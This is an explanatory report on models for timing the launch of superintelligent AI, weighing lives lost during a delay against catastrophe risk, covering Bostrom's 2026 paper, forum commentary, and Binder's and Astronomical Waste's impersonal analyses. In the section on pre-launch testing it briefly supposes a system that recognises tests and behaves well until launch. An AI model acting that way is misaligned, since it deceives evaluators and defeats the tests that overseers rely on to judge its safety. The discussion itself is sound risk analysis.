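# Future generations' welfare in decisions about delaying advanced AI

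## The decision to delay and whose welfare can count in it

Superintelligent AI is a hypothetical form of AI that would far outperform people at almost every intellectual task. Researchers do not yet know how to guarantee that such a system would do what its makers want, and some think a flawed one could kill everyone. One that worked as intended might do enormous good, especially in medicine, where it might cure most diseases and slow or reverse ageing. Delaying development would give researchers longer to find and repair flaws, but in the meantime people would go on dying of conditions the system might have cured, and humanity would still face other dangers, such as nuclear war.

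Ritchie and Mathieu (2023), in *How many people die and how many are born each year?*, put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, or about 173,000 a day. The figure is a projection, since the United Nations estimates behind it run only to 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Number of deaths* (2024). Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the round number of 170,000 and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The number is an upper limit on the lives lost to a day's delay. Even excellent medicine would not prevent every accident, and if the launch was going to fail anyway, launching earlier would not have saved the people who died during the wait.

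Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by contrast, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a worldwide ban on developing such systems. On Bostrom's reading, even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. So the two sides disagree at least partly about how long to wait, and the answer depends on whose losses one counts.

### The quantities in the choice

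*Launch* means the moment when people deploy superintelligent AI at scale. Bostrom concedes that there may be no such moment, only a series of smaller advances and deployments. Timing models still treat launch as a single event, much as people name one year when their town got electricity even though the wiring took a decade.

The *catastrophe probability*, p, is the chance that a launch at a given time kills everyone. Its value today is p0. The definition excludes a launch after which people live on under the permanent rule of a machine, or of the few who control it. One commenter on the forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that such lasting servitude could be worse than death and is a typical result of a near miss.

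The *safety progress rate*, r, is the continuous yearly rate at which the catastrophe probability falls while the launch waits. After t years,

p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt).

Suppose a surgical team loses 20% of its patients in a difficult operation and learns enough each year to cut that share by a tenth, which corresponds to an r of about 0.105. A patient's risk falls to 18% after a one-year wait, 16.2% after two years, and about 7% after ten. Each additional year of waiting reduces the risk by less, with the first year removing two percentage points and the tenth less than one. For AI, the rate is a guess and may not stay constant.

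The *individual mortality rate* is a living person's yearly chance of dying, written m0 before a successful launch and m1 after it. In the US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, a man of 20 has a 0.12% chance of dying within the year, a man of 40 has 0.31%, and a man of 80 has 5.6%. Bostrom replaces these rising rates with a constant m0 of 2.5% a year, roughly the risk of an American man of 71. He chose it because a steady yearly chance of 1 in 40 gives an average of 40 more years of life, his round figure for the world's population. The constant matches that average but not the timing of deaths. The actual rate is below 0.8% a year (63 million deaths among 8.2 billion people), so the constant overstates about threefold the number of people alive today who would die in the first year of a delay. It understates the rate several decades later, when today's population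 is old.

The *background extinction rate*, d, is the yearly chance that something other than the launch destroys humanity during the delay. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, infer from 200,000 years of human survival that the rate from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year. Over a century of waiting, that ceiling adds up to about 0.7%. This survival record is not evidence about the risk from nuclear weapons, which have existed for only about eighty years. Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, lists nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change beside AI among the biggest risks, and none of these has a comparable bound. Extinction is hard to bring about, however. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually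 everyone across every environment that people inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

Launching advanced AI carries a one-time risk, while the risk from waiting accumulates over time. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, calls the one-time risk "transition risk". *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on an earlier book by Bostrom, calls it "step risk" and calls the accumulating risk "state risk".

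Delay can take two forms. Governments and firms can slow development, so the capability arrives later. Taxes on data centres or limits on chip exports probably do this to some degree, whatever their purpose. Developers can also build the system and then wait before deploying it widely. Bostrom defines the launch date as the time until the capability exists plus the length of any deliberate pause afterwards.

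About the same number of people die during a year of delay whether it comes before or after the capability exists, unless the death rate changes. But what researchers can do in that year may differ greatly. Before the capability exists, they can study only weaker precursors and work on theory. Afterwards, they can test the actual system under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their work, so r may be higher for a while. The hazards may also rise, since nearly finished systems could help people make biological weapons. The decision may rest with different people too. Competition among many firms and investors largely sets the pace of development, while a few company leaders or officials might be able to decide on a pause at the end.

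### Whose welfare

The same delay can look cheap or ruinous depending on whom one counts. Four groups matter here.

| Whose welfare counts | Who belongs to the group | What waiting costs them | What a failed launch costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | One person | One's own chance of dying before the launch | The rest of one's life |
| Everyone now alive | About 8.2 billion people | The lives of those who die before the launch | All their remaining years |
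| One's descendants | Children, grandchildren and later offspring, living and unborn | Living descendants age like everyone else; unborn ones do not | Living descendants die; unborn ones never exist |
| All future generations | Everyone who might ever live | The danger of extinction during the wait, and a later start to a better world | Every later life |

The cost of a late start is the subject of Bostrom's 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste".

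The boundaries between these groups are less firm than they look in a table. A woman who counts only her daughter and young grandson stays within the group of people now alive, though she gives her own family more weight than strangers. Once she cares about her grandson's future children, her concern extends beyond that group. The group of people now alive also changes over time. Ritchie and Mathieu report projections of around 135 million births a year for the next two decades, so about 1.35 billion people would be born during a ten-year delay. A count fixed on the day of the decision leaves them out, even though they would face the same risk as everyone else on the day of the launch.

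This report distinguishes three attitudes towards these groups. A *selfish* chooser counts only her own welfare. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only because of how it affects particular people; in the timing models, these are the people now alive. On an *impersonal view*, the welfare of all possible future people counts, including those whose existence depends on our choice.

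Strict person-affecting views give no weight to people whose existence depends on the choice, and moderate ones give them some. Other versions count anyone who will exist whichever option we take. For AI timing, counting these people changes little in the long run, because a different launch date would alter who has children with whom, and when. After a few generations, hardly anyone would exist in both outcomes.

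The person-affecting view is distinct from selfishness, though the two are easy to confuse, and some readers of Bostrom's paper came close to doing so. In the comments on the forum version, Oliver Habryka compared the stance to that of someone who wants to stay alive and is indifferent to killing other people for it. Another commenter answered that such views are "certainly not selfish" and that people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold them. The second commenter is right about the concept. A healthy woman of 25 who could comfortably wait twenty years for a safer launch might still want an early one because more than a billion strangers would die in those twenty years. She would be acting against her own interest for the sake of others, and she need not give any weight to the unborn to do it.

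Habryka's complaint has more force against the narrower approach of counting only the welfare of people now alive, which ignores whether anyone comes after them. He later said this was his target. In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit made the related objection that ordinary living people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, and that a tally of life-years misses these wishes. Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences, but defended the narrower analysis as one component of a more plausible, complex view.

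Future generations' welfare can therefore count in the decision in two ways. On the impersonal view, it counts directly. On a person-affecting view that respects what people want, it counts to the extent that living people care about it, which is an empirical question. If living people care enough, someone who rejects every philosophical argument for counting the unborn could still have a reason to accept a longer delay for their sake.

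### One death and the end of humanity

Ordinary deaths do not prevent later generations from existing. In 2025, 63 million people died and 132 million were born. Extinction would end the lives of everyone alive and also prevent every life that would have followed.

Someone who counts only the welfare of people now alive can measure both sides of the decision in deaths. Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people at once, and she can weigh the chance of that against the deaths that would accumulate during a delay. If she also counts later generations, extinction includes the further loss of those generations. Ordinary mortality during the delay includes no matching loss, because people not yet born cannot die of old age while they wait.

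Delay can still harm the unborn. Humanity may destroy itself before the launch, so the background extinction rate matters greatly to anyone who prioritizes their welfare. If the delay is long, some of them will also be born before it ends and begin to age. But the 170,000 deaths a day, which are the main harm of delay for people now alive, fall on people who already exist.

Bostrom notes that one could read the catastrophe probability as the expected fraction of the population that a launch kills. A launch with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone has the same expected number of deaths, about 820 million, as a launch that is certain to kill one person in ten. Someone who adds up only the expected losses of the living has no reason to prefer either. For later generations the launches are very different, because humanity is sure to survive only the second.

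Habryka offered a converse case, in which everyone in the world becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until death. Nobody dies early, but humanity ends. If only the welfare of existing people counts, nothing is wrong with this outcome, since they are stipulated to stay happy. Habryka was confident that practically any elected politician would call it a catastrophe. That is a conjecture, and even if it is true, the politicians might be thinking of the last generation's loneliness, which the example excludes only by stipulation. Still, anyone who finds the infertile world terrible for reasons beyond the feelings of the people in it already gives some weight to the existence of later generations.

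Large disasters that fall short of extinction lie between these cases. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill most people now alive and still leave enough survivors for humanity to recover over some centuries. Such a disaster would be nearly as bad as extinction for people now alive, but it may be far less bad on an impersonal view, provided that humanity does recover. The two kinds of chooser can therefore disagree about which dangers are strong reasons against waiting, as well as about how long to wait.

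### Kinds of evidence

Most of the evidence on these questions is theoretical. Formal models work out which delay is best, given values for the quantities above and a decision about whom to count. They can show which assumption an answer depends on, but not whether that assumption is true, and there is no record of past launches from which to estimate p0 or r. Philosophical arguments test whether a reason for counting or ignoring the unborn gives acceptable verdicts in other cases, such as the infertile world. These arguments rely on considered judgements, on which careful people differ. Surveys and experiments can find out what people say they value, though answers may shift with the wording, and respondents can profess concern for posterity without giving anything up. People's decisions about saving and having children, and governments' spending on nuclear waste storage, involve real trade-offs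 but are harder to interpret. A voter who does nothing for the people of the year 2300 may not care about them, or may see no way to help.

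## Timing models that count only people now alive

Most earlier work on when to launch advanced AI took the impersonal view. Bostrom instead works out which date would be best for people now alive. He starts with a choice between launching immediately and never launching, adds the option of waiting for safer technology, and then relaxes his assumptions one by one.

### Launching now or never

Suppose the average person alive today has 40 years left without superintelligence, and a successful launch would bring medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. In symbols, m0 is 1/40 and m1 is 1/1,400.

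If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability p, life expectancy under a decision to launch is (1 − p) × 1,400 years. This exceeds 40 years whenever

p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The break-even risk rises if life after the launch is also better. If q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after the launch, the break-even risk is 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0), or 98.6% when life is twice as good. It is much lower if medicine improves less. When a successful launch adds only 20 years to the 40, Bostrom puts the break-even risk at 33% for life of the same quality and 67% for life twice as good.

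Some readers took the 97% as a risk that Bostrom thought people should accept. Bostrom replied in the comments on the forum version that this reading could be highly misleading. The figure means only that a launch raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, under the stated assumptions. At a risk of 96%, for example, a launch offers a 4% chance of 1,400 years and a 96% chance of immediate death. That averages 56 years, but few people with 40 good years ahead of them would take the gamble.

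The calculation also compares launching with never launching. If ten years of research could make the system much safer, launching today could be better than never launching but still far worse than launching in ten years. The calculation assumes that everyone would receive the new medicine, but one commenter pointed out that if only 3,000 billionaires received it, the world's average life expectancy would hardly change.

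Another commenter thought the 1,400-year figure looked arbitrary, since Bostrom could as easily have chosen a million. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily", to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. Once waiting is an option, the choice of figure matters less than one might expect.

### The best date for a launch

A person with a constant yearly death rate of m0 has a chance of e^(−m0 × t) of surviving until a launch t years from now. Bostrom writes her expected remaining years of life as

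E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 × t))/m0 + e^(−m0 × t) × (1 − p(t))/m1.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date is the one at which a little more waiting no longer raises E(t). Setting the derivative to zero gives the launch threshold:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

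If today's risk, p0, is already at or below p*, launching at once is best. Otherwise the best delay is the time the risk takes to fall to p*:

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/p*).

If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105. The threshold is then 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%, and the risk takes 9.4 years to fall that far. Life expectancy is 700 years with an immediate launch and about 910 with a launch at the best date. Waiting therefore adds about 210 years of life expectancy, but people face a 21% chance of dying before the launch.

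The wait stops there because another year would lose as much life expectancy as it gains. While the risk is still 50%, safety work reduces it by about 5.3 percentage points a year. Each point adds 14 years of life expectancy (1% of 1,400), so a year's work adds roughly 74 years. A year's wait also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch and losing an even chance of 1,400 years. That is an expected loss of 17.5 years, or 16.5 after counting the year lived while waiting. As the risk falls, each year of work removes less of it, and death during the wait forfeits more because the launch has become likelier to succeed. At 18.6%, the gain and the net loss are both about 27.5 years.

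The following delays come from Bostrom's table for this model, with one cell corrected.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
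| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The corrected cell is for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year. The published table gives 14.3 years there, the same value as the cell beside it. A commenter who rebuilt the model in code reported that the value should be about 31.4 years, and the formula gives the same result.

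Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. If research barely reduces the risk, people die during a delay that makes the launch little safer, and if research reduces it quickly, only a short delay is needed. With a starting risk of 50%, the longest delay the formula gives is about 9.6 years, when research removes roughly 8% of the remaining risk each year. Delays of several decades appear only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. With a 99% risk and progress of 0.1% a year, for example, the best delay is 58 years.

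The length of life after a launch has little effect on the result once it reaches several centuries. If people could live forever, the threshold in the worked case would rise from 18.6% to 19.2%, and the delay would shorten by about three months. If a launch added only 20 years to the 40, the threshold would drop to 6.4% and the delay would grow to almost 20 years. So the case for a short delay depends on medicine that does much more than cure a few diseases, but not on the specific figure of 1,400 years.

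The best date is also not much better than nearby dates. In the worked case, launching after 5 or 15 years gives a life expectancy of about 875 years, 4% less than the best. The commenter who found the error in the table used this to work out how far a modest sacrifice by people now alive could reduce the risk for later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay for the living is 8 months, which gives them 1,120 expected years. If they gave up a tenth of those years, they could wait about 11 years, and the risk would be near 6% instead of nearly 19%.

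### The death rate at the moment of launch

The worked example keeps the constant death rate of 2.5% a year, about three times today's actual rate. This difference strongly affects timing but not the now-or-never comparison, which depends only on average life expectancy.

When death rates change over time, the same derivation gives the same formula for the threshold, except that m0 becomes the average death rate among survivors at the time of launch. This is because waiting another year exposes people to that year's risk of dying, and everyone who survives a successful launch has the same 1,400 years ahead. If the death rate among today's population has risen to 1% by launch, the threshold is 8% instead of 18.6%, and a starting risk of 50% calls for a wait of about 17 years instead of 9. With the same starting risk and death rate, the longest delay that any steady rate of progress could justify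 rises from under 10 years to about 26.

These figures are illustrative, and the refinements below would change them, but they suggest that the single-digit delays in Bostrom's tables come partly from his assumption of a constant death rate. As in Bostrom's model, delay still has a limit, which depends on how fast research reduces the risk.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

People may care less about what happens to them in the distant future simply because it is distant. Economists call this pure time preference. Bostrom models it by reducing the weight of each later year at a rate ρ, on top of the chance of not living to see it. The threshold becomes

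p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + r).

Since ρ appears only in the denominator, discounting always lowers the threshold and so lengthens the wait. It reduces the value of the centuries that a successful launch would add far more than the value of the next few decades. At a rate of 3%, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 undiscounted years and 40 are worth about 18, so a successful launch less than doubles the value of the years people can expect to live. The break-even risk in the now-or-never choice therefore falls from 97% to 44%. In the worked case, the best delay grows from 9.4 years to 11.3. The change is much larger where progress is slow. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, an immediate launch was best without discounting, but at a 3% rate the best delay is 29 years.

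Life after a launch might be better as well as longer, with less illness and poverty. This raises the threshold, because people would spend each year of waiting in worse conditions than they would have after a launch. In the worked case with 3% discounting, the delay falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if a year after the launch is worth two years before it, and to 4.1 if it is worth ten.

Further improvements hardly matter. However good life becomes, the threshold cannot exceed

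(m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + r),

which is 34% in this case and corresponds to a delay of about 3.6 years. If the prize is large enough, the years before the launch count for almost nothing beside it, and all that matters is the chance of reaching it. Someone who dies in a failed launch misses the prize just as surely as someone who dies waiting. Its size therefore drops out of the comparison, and what remains is a race between the safety work and the deaths and discounting that go on meanwhile.

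Bostrom notes that a higher discount rate can favour an earlier launch when life afterwards would be sufficiently better, because waiting postpones the improvement. In the worked case, when life afterwards is twice as good, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the delay from 7.7 years to 5.7. His tables show that the effect also depends on the rate of safety progress. With life again twice as good, a starting risk of 80% and progress of 1% a year, the same rise lengthens the delay from 21.9 years to 31.4.

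So far each extra year has counted as much as the last, so a 1,400-year life is worth 35 lives of 40 years. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Bostrom captures this reluctance with a utility function in which the value of x discounted, quality-adjusted years is proportional to x^(1−γ). Health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives imply a γ of about 0.15 to 0.35. At his middle value of 0.26, doubling a person's years makes her life only 1.67 times as valuable, so she would need at least a 60% chance of winning to take the bet.

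| Version of the model, with 10% yearly safety progress | Starting risk 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With 3% discounting and life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

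Diminishing returns lengthen the delay, but by less than two years in this row of cases. When the starting risk is 50% or more, about 21% risk remains at the best date. Bostrom also tried an exponential utility function, which gave broadly similar delays. Both results are hard to interpret because nobody has had to choose between an ordinary lifespan and many centuries, and a function that fits choices about decades may not fit choices about centuries.

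### A burst of progress once the system exists

Safety research may speed up once researchers can work on the real system instead of weaker precursors. Bostrom expects rapid progress at first, then slower progress as researchers solve the easier problems.

He assumes that the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after the capability arrives, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the following five years, and 2% indefinitely after that. At these rates, the risk falls by nearly half in the first 1.3 years. The scenarios also differ in how long the capability takes to arrive (up to 20 years) and in how fast safety improves before then.

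If the capability arrives in five years and safety improves by 10% a year until then, the best pause after it arrives is under four months for a risk of 20% today, 1.3 years for 50%, and three years for 80%. The best pauses in the other scenarios are similar, and the longest is 6.3 years.

These lengths largely reflect the assumed schedule. Of the 44 cases in Bostrom's table in which some pause is best, 32 have a pause of exactly 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, the points at which one stage ends and a slower one begins. Under the threshold formula, fast progress makes r large and the threshold low, which favors waiting. When a stage ends, r drops, the threshold jumps, and a risk that was too high becomes low enough to accept. Had Bostrom assumed three years of rapid progress instead of a little over one, many of his "brief" pauses would have lasted about three years. The results therefore support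 waiting for as long as the research is going well.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the arrival of the capability. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 20%, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years before the capability would otherwise have existed. When the starting risk is 80%, the best plan is to let development proceed at its normal pace and then wait three years. The general strategy, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to move quickly through the stage where safety research is slow, then take more care in the stage where it is fast.

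One commenter compared the plan to driving at a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. The plan assumes that someone will be able to stop, even though a race to build the system may leave rivals only months apart. It also assumes that the later burst of progress will be just as large after hurried development as after slow development. In the model, hurrying loses only the safety work that people would have done in the skipped years. If those years would also have produced the tools and trained researchers that make the burst possible, the model understates the loss from hurrying.

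### Changes in the death rate during a pause

The best pause also depends on how dangerous the world is while people wait. Bostrom thinks that if mortality changes suddenly around the time the capability arrives, it is more likely to rise than fall, because nearly finished systems could create new dangers quickly, while new medicines have to go through long trials before they save many lives.

In the scenario where the capability exists today, later progress is slow and the starting risk is 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years at the usual death rate and 2.6 years if the death rate doubles. If instead medicine brought mortality straight down to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause would be 18 years with 3% discounting and 34 years with 1.5%.

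A longer wait could make sense even before medicine that slows aging is available, as long as it is expected soon. Bostrom calculates that if doctors were confident of cutting age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for a much safer AI launch would carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now.

A commenter objected that the paper explores this possibility without estimating how likely it is. For a 30-year-old, a reasonable chance of effective anti-ageing treatment within a few decades, with or without superintelligence, would be a strong reason to wait. The objection is fair, since the best date depends on expected future death rates as well as today's. Bostrom accepted in the comments that advances in longevity medicine, or in freezing people for later revival, would justify a longer delay, but added that technical progress on longevity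 had been slow. He also thought that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace.

### Testing before the launch

Bostrom also considers a decision-maker who, unlike those in the models so far, does not know how dangerous the system is. She thinks the probability of catastrophe when the capability arrives is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, she tests the system. The chance of failing a test equals the true risk at that moment, so a system with a 30% risk fails 30% of the time. After each result, she updates her estimate and decides whether to launch or continue the safety work.

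The seven values average 50% at first and 40% by the time of the first test. A pass lowers her estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. A single result can therefore change her estimate considerably, though the tests are poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one.

With tests, the best plan is to let the results determine when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. In one of the eight scenarios, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing increases expected utility in all eight scenarios, by at most 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive, and notes that real tests could also guide safety work.

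The calculation assumes that dangerous systems fail tests in proportion to their danger. If a system could recognise a test and behave well until the launch, passing would be much weaker evidence that it was safe. Tests would be useless if the people in charge had already decided to launch whatever the result.

### Priority for the worse off

No single launch date is best for everyone. Applied to individuals with the worked case's starting values, the threshold formula gives a best delay of about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and nearly 13 years for someone with 60. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one.

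Many theories of justice give extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, an idea known as prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that it favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor would mostly benefit from one. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, so their younger populations don't give them a stronger interest in delay.

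If length of life determines who is badly off, the argument depends on how it is measured. Giving priority to people with few years left puts more weight on the old and favors an earlier launch, while giving priority to people who have lived few years so far puts more weight on the young. Bostrom rejects the second measure with an example. A boy of 10 and a man of 20 have a disease that will kill each of them at age 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. The boy does not seem to have a stronger claim merely because he has lived fewer years.

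The delay would be considerably longer on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, which holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. An early launch would then put the young at risk of missing their 70 years, and the extra centuries of life would hardly count in its favour. Bostrom suspects that the view appeals to people because old age today often brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch is supposed to remove. He cites a 1998 study by Tsevat and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but weak evidence about whether they would want several hundred years more.

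A commenter noted that most people seem to give extreme longevity no priority and asked how the trade-off would look for them. The model with quality of life covers this case if a launch leaves the death rate unchanged. Without discounting, the threshold risk is then (1 − q0/q1) × m0/(m0 + r). A person who expected life to be twice as good but no longer would launch once the risk fell to 9.6%, which takes about 16 years in the worked case. If she expected life to be neither better nor longer, she would not accept any risk.

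### Rerunning the model every year

Another commenter suspected an infinite regress. Suppose the model gives a best delay of three years. A year later, some people have died and others have been born, and the average person alive still has 40 years left to live. Since the model counts only people alive at the time, the commenter argued, it should again give a delay of three years, and so on indefinitely.

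When the best delay is recalculated a year later, the population is not the only thing that has changed, because safety work has also lowered the risk. In the worked case, the best delay today is 9.4 years. After one year the risk has fallen from 50% to 45%, and the best remaining delay is 8.4 years. After five years the risk is 29.5% and the remaining delay is 4.4 years. By the tenth year the risk has fallen below 18.6%, and the best choice in the model is to launch immediately.

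The threshold depends on the death rates before and after launch and on the rate of safety progress, r, but not on how many people are alive or who they are. As long as these rates stay the same, each new population has the same threshold and benefits from all the safety work done so far, so the launch date does not change. Even a halt in safety progress would not usually extend the wait. With r at zero and no discounting, the threshold rises to 97%, so a risk that stalled at 30% would be a reason to launch, because waiting would not reduce it further.

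The regress can return if safety progress fails to accumulate. Developers might keep replacing the planned system with a more powerful one, so that each year's research only offsets that year's added danger and the risk stays at 50%. Each new calculation based on a 10% yearly fall in risk would then give another delay of 9.4 years. A decision-maker who noticed that the forecast was wrong would have to recalculate with a lower r.

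In a footnote, Bostrom describes two other ways a delay might never end. Some people discount the next few moments far more steeply than the distant future, like a swimmer who is keen to swim until she has to enter the cold water. Such people could decide at every launch date that it is too soon. Or the decision might always rest with people who are neither old nor ill. They would prefer to wait, and by the time they had aged, younger people would have replaced them.

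The threshold formula suggests that the second danger is limited. An American man of 40 has a yearly death risk of about 0.3%. In the worked case, a committee always made up of such men, each counting only his own survival, would launch after some 30 years, once the risk reached about 2%. The delay would be much longer than would suit the elderly, but it would end. Waiting would always look better only if the committee's death rate were already as low as the rate after a launch, as it is for the healthiest people in their early twenties. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, and he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

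### The scope of the paper

The models treat the launch date as if somebody could set it at will. Bostrom points out that nobody has such control and that trying to impose a pause could backfire, for instance by driving the work underground. He concludes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Jan Kulveit predicted in the comments that people would nonetheless cite the paper in informal arguments for acceleration, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

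The paper briefly discusses people's concern for their relatives, but its formulas leave this out and give no value to anyone born after the decision. Bostrom says he is "leaving an analysis from the impersonal perspective for future work", and in the forum version he adds that this work "might never get done". The text on his website is still version 1.0 and does not include that analysis.

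## Timing models that count the whole human future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) counts every possible future life, unlike Bostrom's 2026 paper on people now alive. It estimates what humanity loses when the technology for settling space arrives late. The 2003 paper is about technological progress in general, but its argument applies directly to launching superintelligent AI, and it favours far more patience than the models for people now alive.

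### Speed and safety in "Astronomical Waste"

The estimate starts from the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10^13 stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10^42 operations a second, and 10^17 a second are probably enough to simulate a human brain. Computers around all of these stars could then simulate 10^38 people. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that simulated people are possible, Bostrom also estimates the loss for ordinary humans. With ten billion around each star, it is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second, compared with about two actual deaths a second today.

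Nobody knows whether humanity could ever settle a supercluster, but Bostrom says it matters only that the number of possible future lives is huge. He concludes that safety should come first, even though numbers this large seem to favor the fastest possible progress, because a delay would lose only a tiny fraction of a very long future and extinction would lose all of it.

Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a way to picture this. Plot the value of humanity's existence at each moment, and the value of the whole future is the area under the curve. Suppose the curve is flat and the future lasts T years. A delay of D years loses a share D/T of the area, while cutting the risk of extinction by Δp saves a share Δp. The two balance when

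D = Δp × T.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. This matches the figure in "Astronomical Waste", where Bostrom writes "over 10 million years". The conclusion also holds for much shorter futures. If humanity had only 100,000 years left, a percentage point would still be worth a thousand years of delay.

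The same formula applies to a single person. If she has 1,400 years ahead of her, a percentage point is worth 14 years, more than enough to justify a few years of safety research. She still cannot wait long, because she may die before the launch. Humanity as a whole does not have this problem, since new people replace those who die.

Bostrom's argument works on any view, utilitarian or not, that adds up value across people and gives later lives the same weight as earlier ones. He thinks it can still hold if both conditions are relaxed somewhat.

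A late start may not cause even a small loss. Ord (2024) argues in *On the value of advancing progress* that faster progress may be good or bad, depending on whether it also brings forward humanity's end. If the end has a fixed date, set for instance by the death of the stars, a year's delay means one year fewer at the highest level humanity reaches. But the end may depend on progress. Ord's example, in Forethought's edition of the essay, is a technology that inevitably destroys humanity soon after its discovery. In that case, a year's delay also postpones the end by a year, and humanity gains an extra year at today's level.

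### Existing people in the 2003 argument

Bostrom also considered utilitarians who take a person-affecting view. If none of the six billion people alive in 2003 had a realistic chance of living to see space settled, extinction would shorten their lives by about 40 years each. He compared this loss to the toll of poverty, hunger and disease, and thought such a utilitarian should treat extinction as one very important problem among several.

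The balance changes if some people now alive might survive that long, perhaps because medicine learns to stop ageing. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance below 1%. Survivors might live for billions of years with greatly expanded mental powers, so even a 1% chance of this could be worth more than everything else in a person's life. Someone alive today could miss it by dying in a catastrophe that kills everyone, or by dying of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom concluded that this kind of utilitarian has to weigh speed against safety, while someone who counts all future lives should always choose safety. His 2026 models work out the trade-off between speed and safety for the first view in detail.

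The second half does not specify how long to wait. The exchange rate shows how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, but waiting is not safe if something else can destroy humanity in the meantime. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, an early study of the lives lost to late colonisation, gives this danger as another reason to think its estimate of the loss is too low. A civilisation is more vulnerable to extinction before it spreads into space, so settling later means more years at greater risk.

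### The date with the best odds for humanity

Binder's 2021 model includes this danger in the timing decision. Its only objective is to maximise the chance that humanity gets through a safe launch. It leaves out welfare before the launch, assigns every success the same value, and has no penalty for starting late. On Bostrom's figures, leaving out that penalty is harmless, because a year's delay loses only a billionth of the total value of a billion-year future, while a background extinction rate of 0.1% a year removes a thousandth of it in expectation.

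Humanity can fail in two ways. Something else may destroy it during the wait, or the launch may. The chance of avoiding both is

W(t) = e^(−d × t) × (1 − p(t)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving t years of background danger, and the second is the chance that the launch then succeeds. Waiting longer lowers the first and raises the second. The best date comes when a further year would raise the chance of a safe launch by the same proportion as it lowers the chance of surviving to see it. If the catastrophe probability falls at a steady rate r, this happens when r × p/(1 − p) = d, and the launch threshold is

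p* = d/(d + r).

The best delay is again the time the risk takes to fall to that level, (1/r) × ln(p0/p*).

In Binder's example, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and the background extinction rate is 0.1% a year. The threshold for launching is then about 1%. If the risk today is 50%, it takes about 38 years to fall that far. At the start, a year of safety work adds about five percentage points to the chance of a safe launch, while the background danger subtracts one-twentieth of a point. After 38 years, each amounts to a tenth of a point, so further delay brings no net gain.

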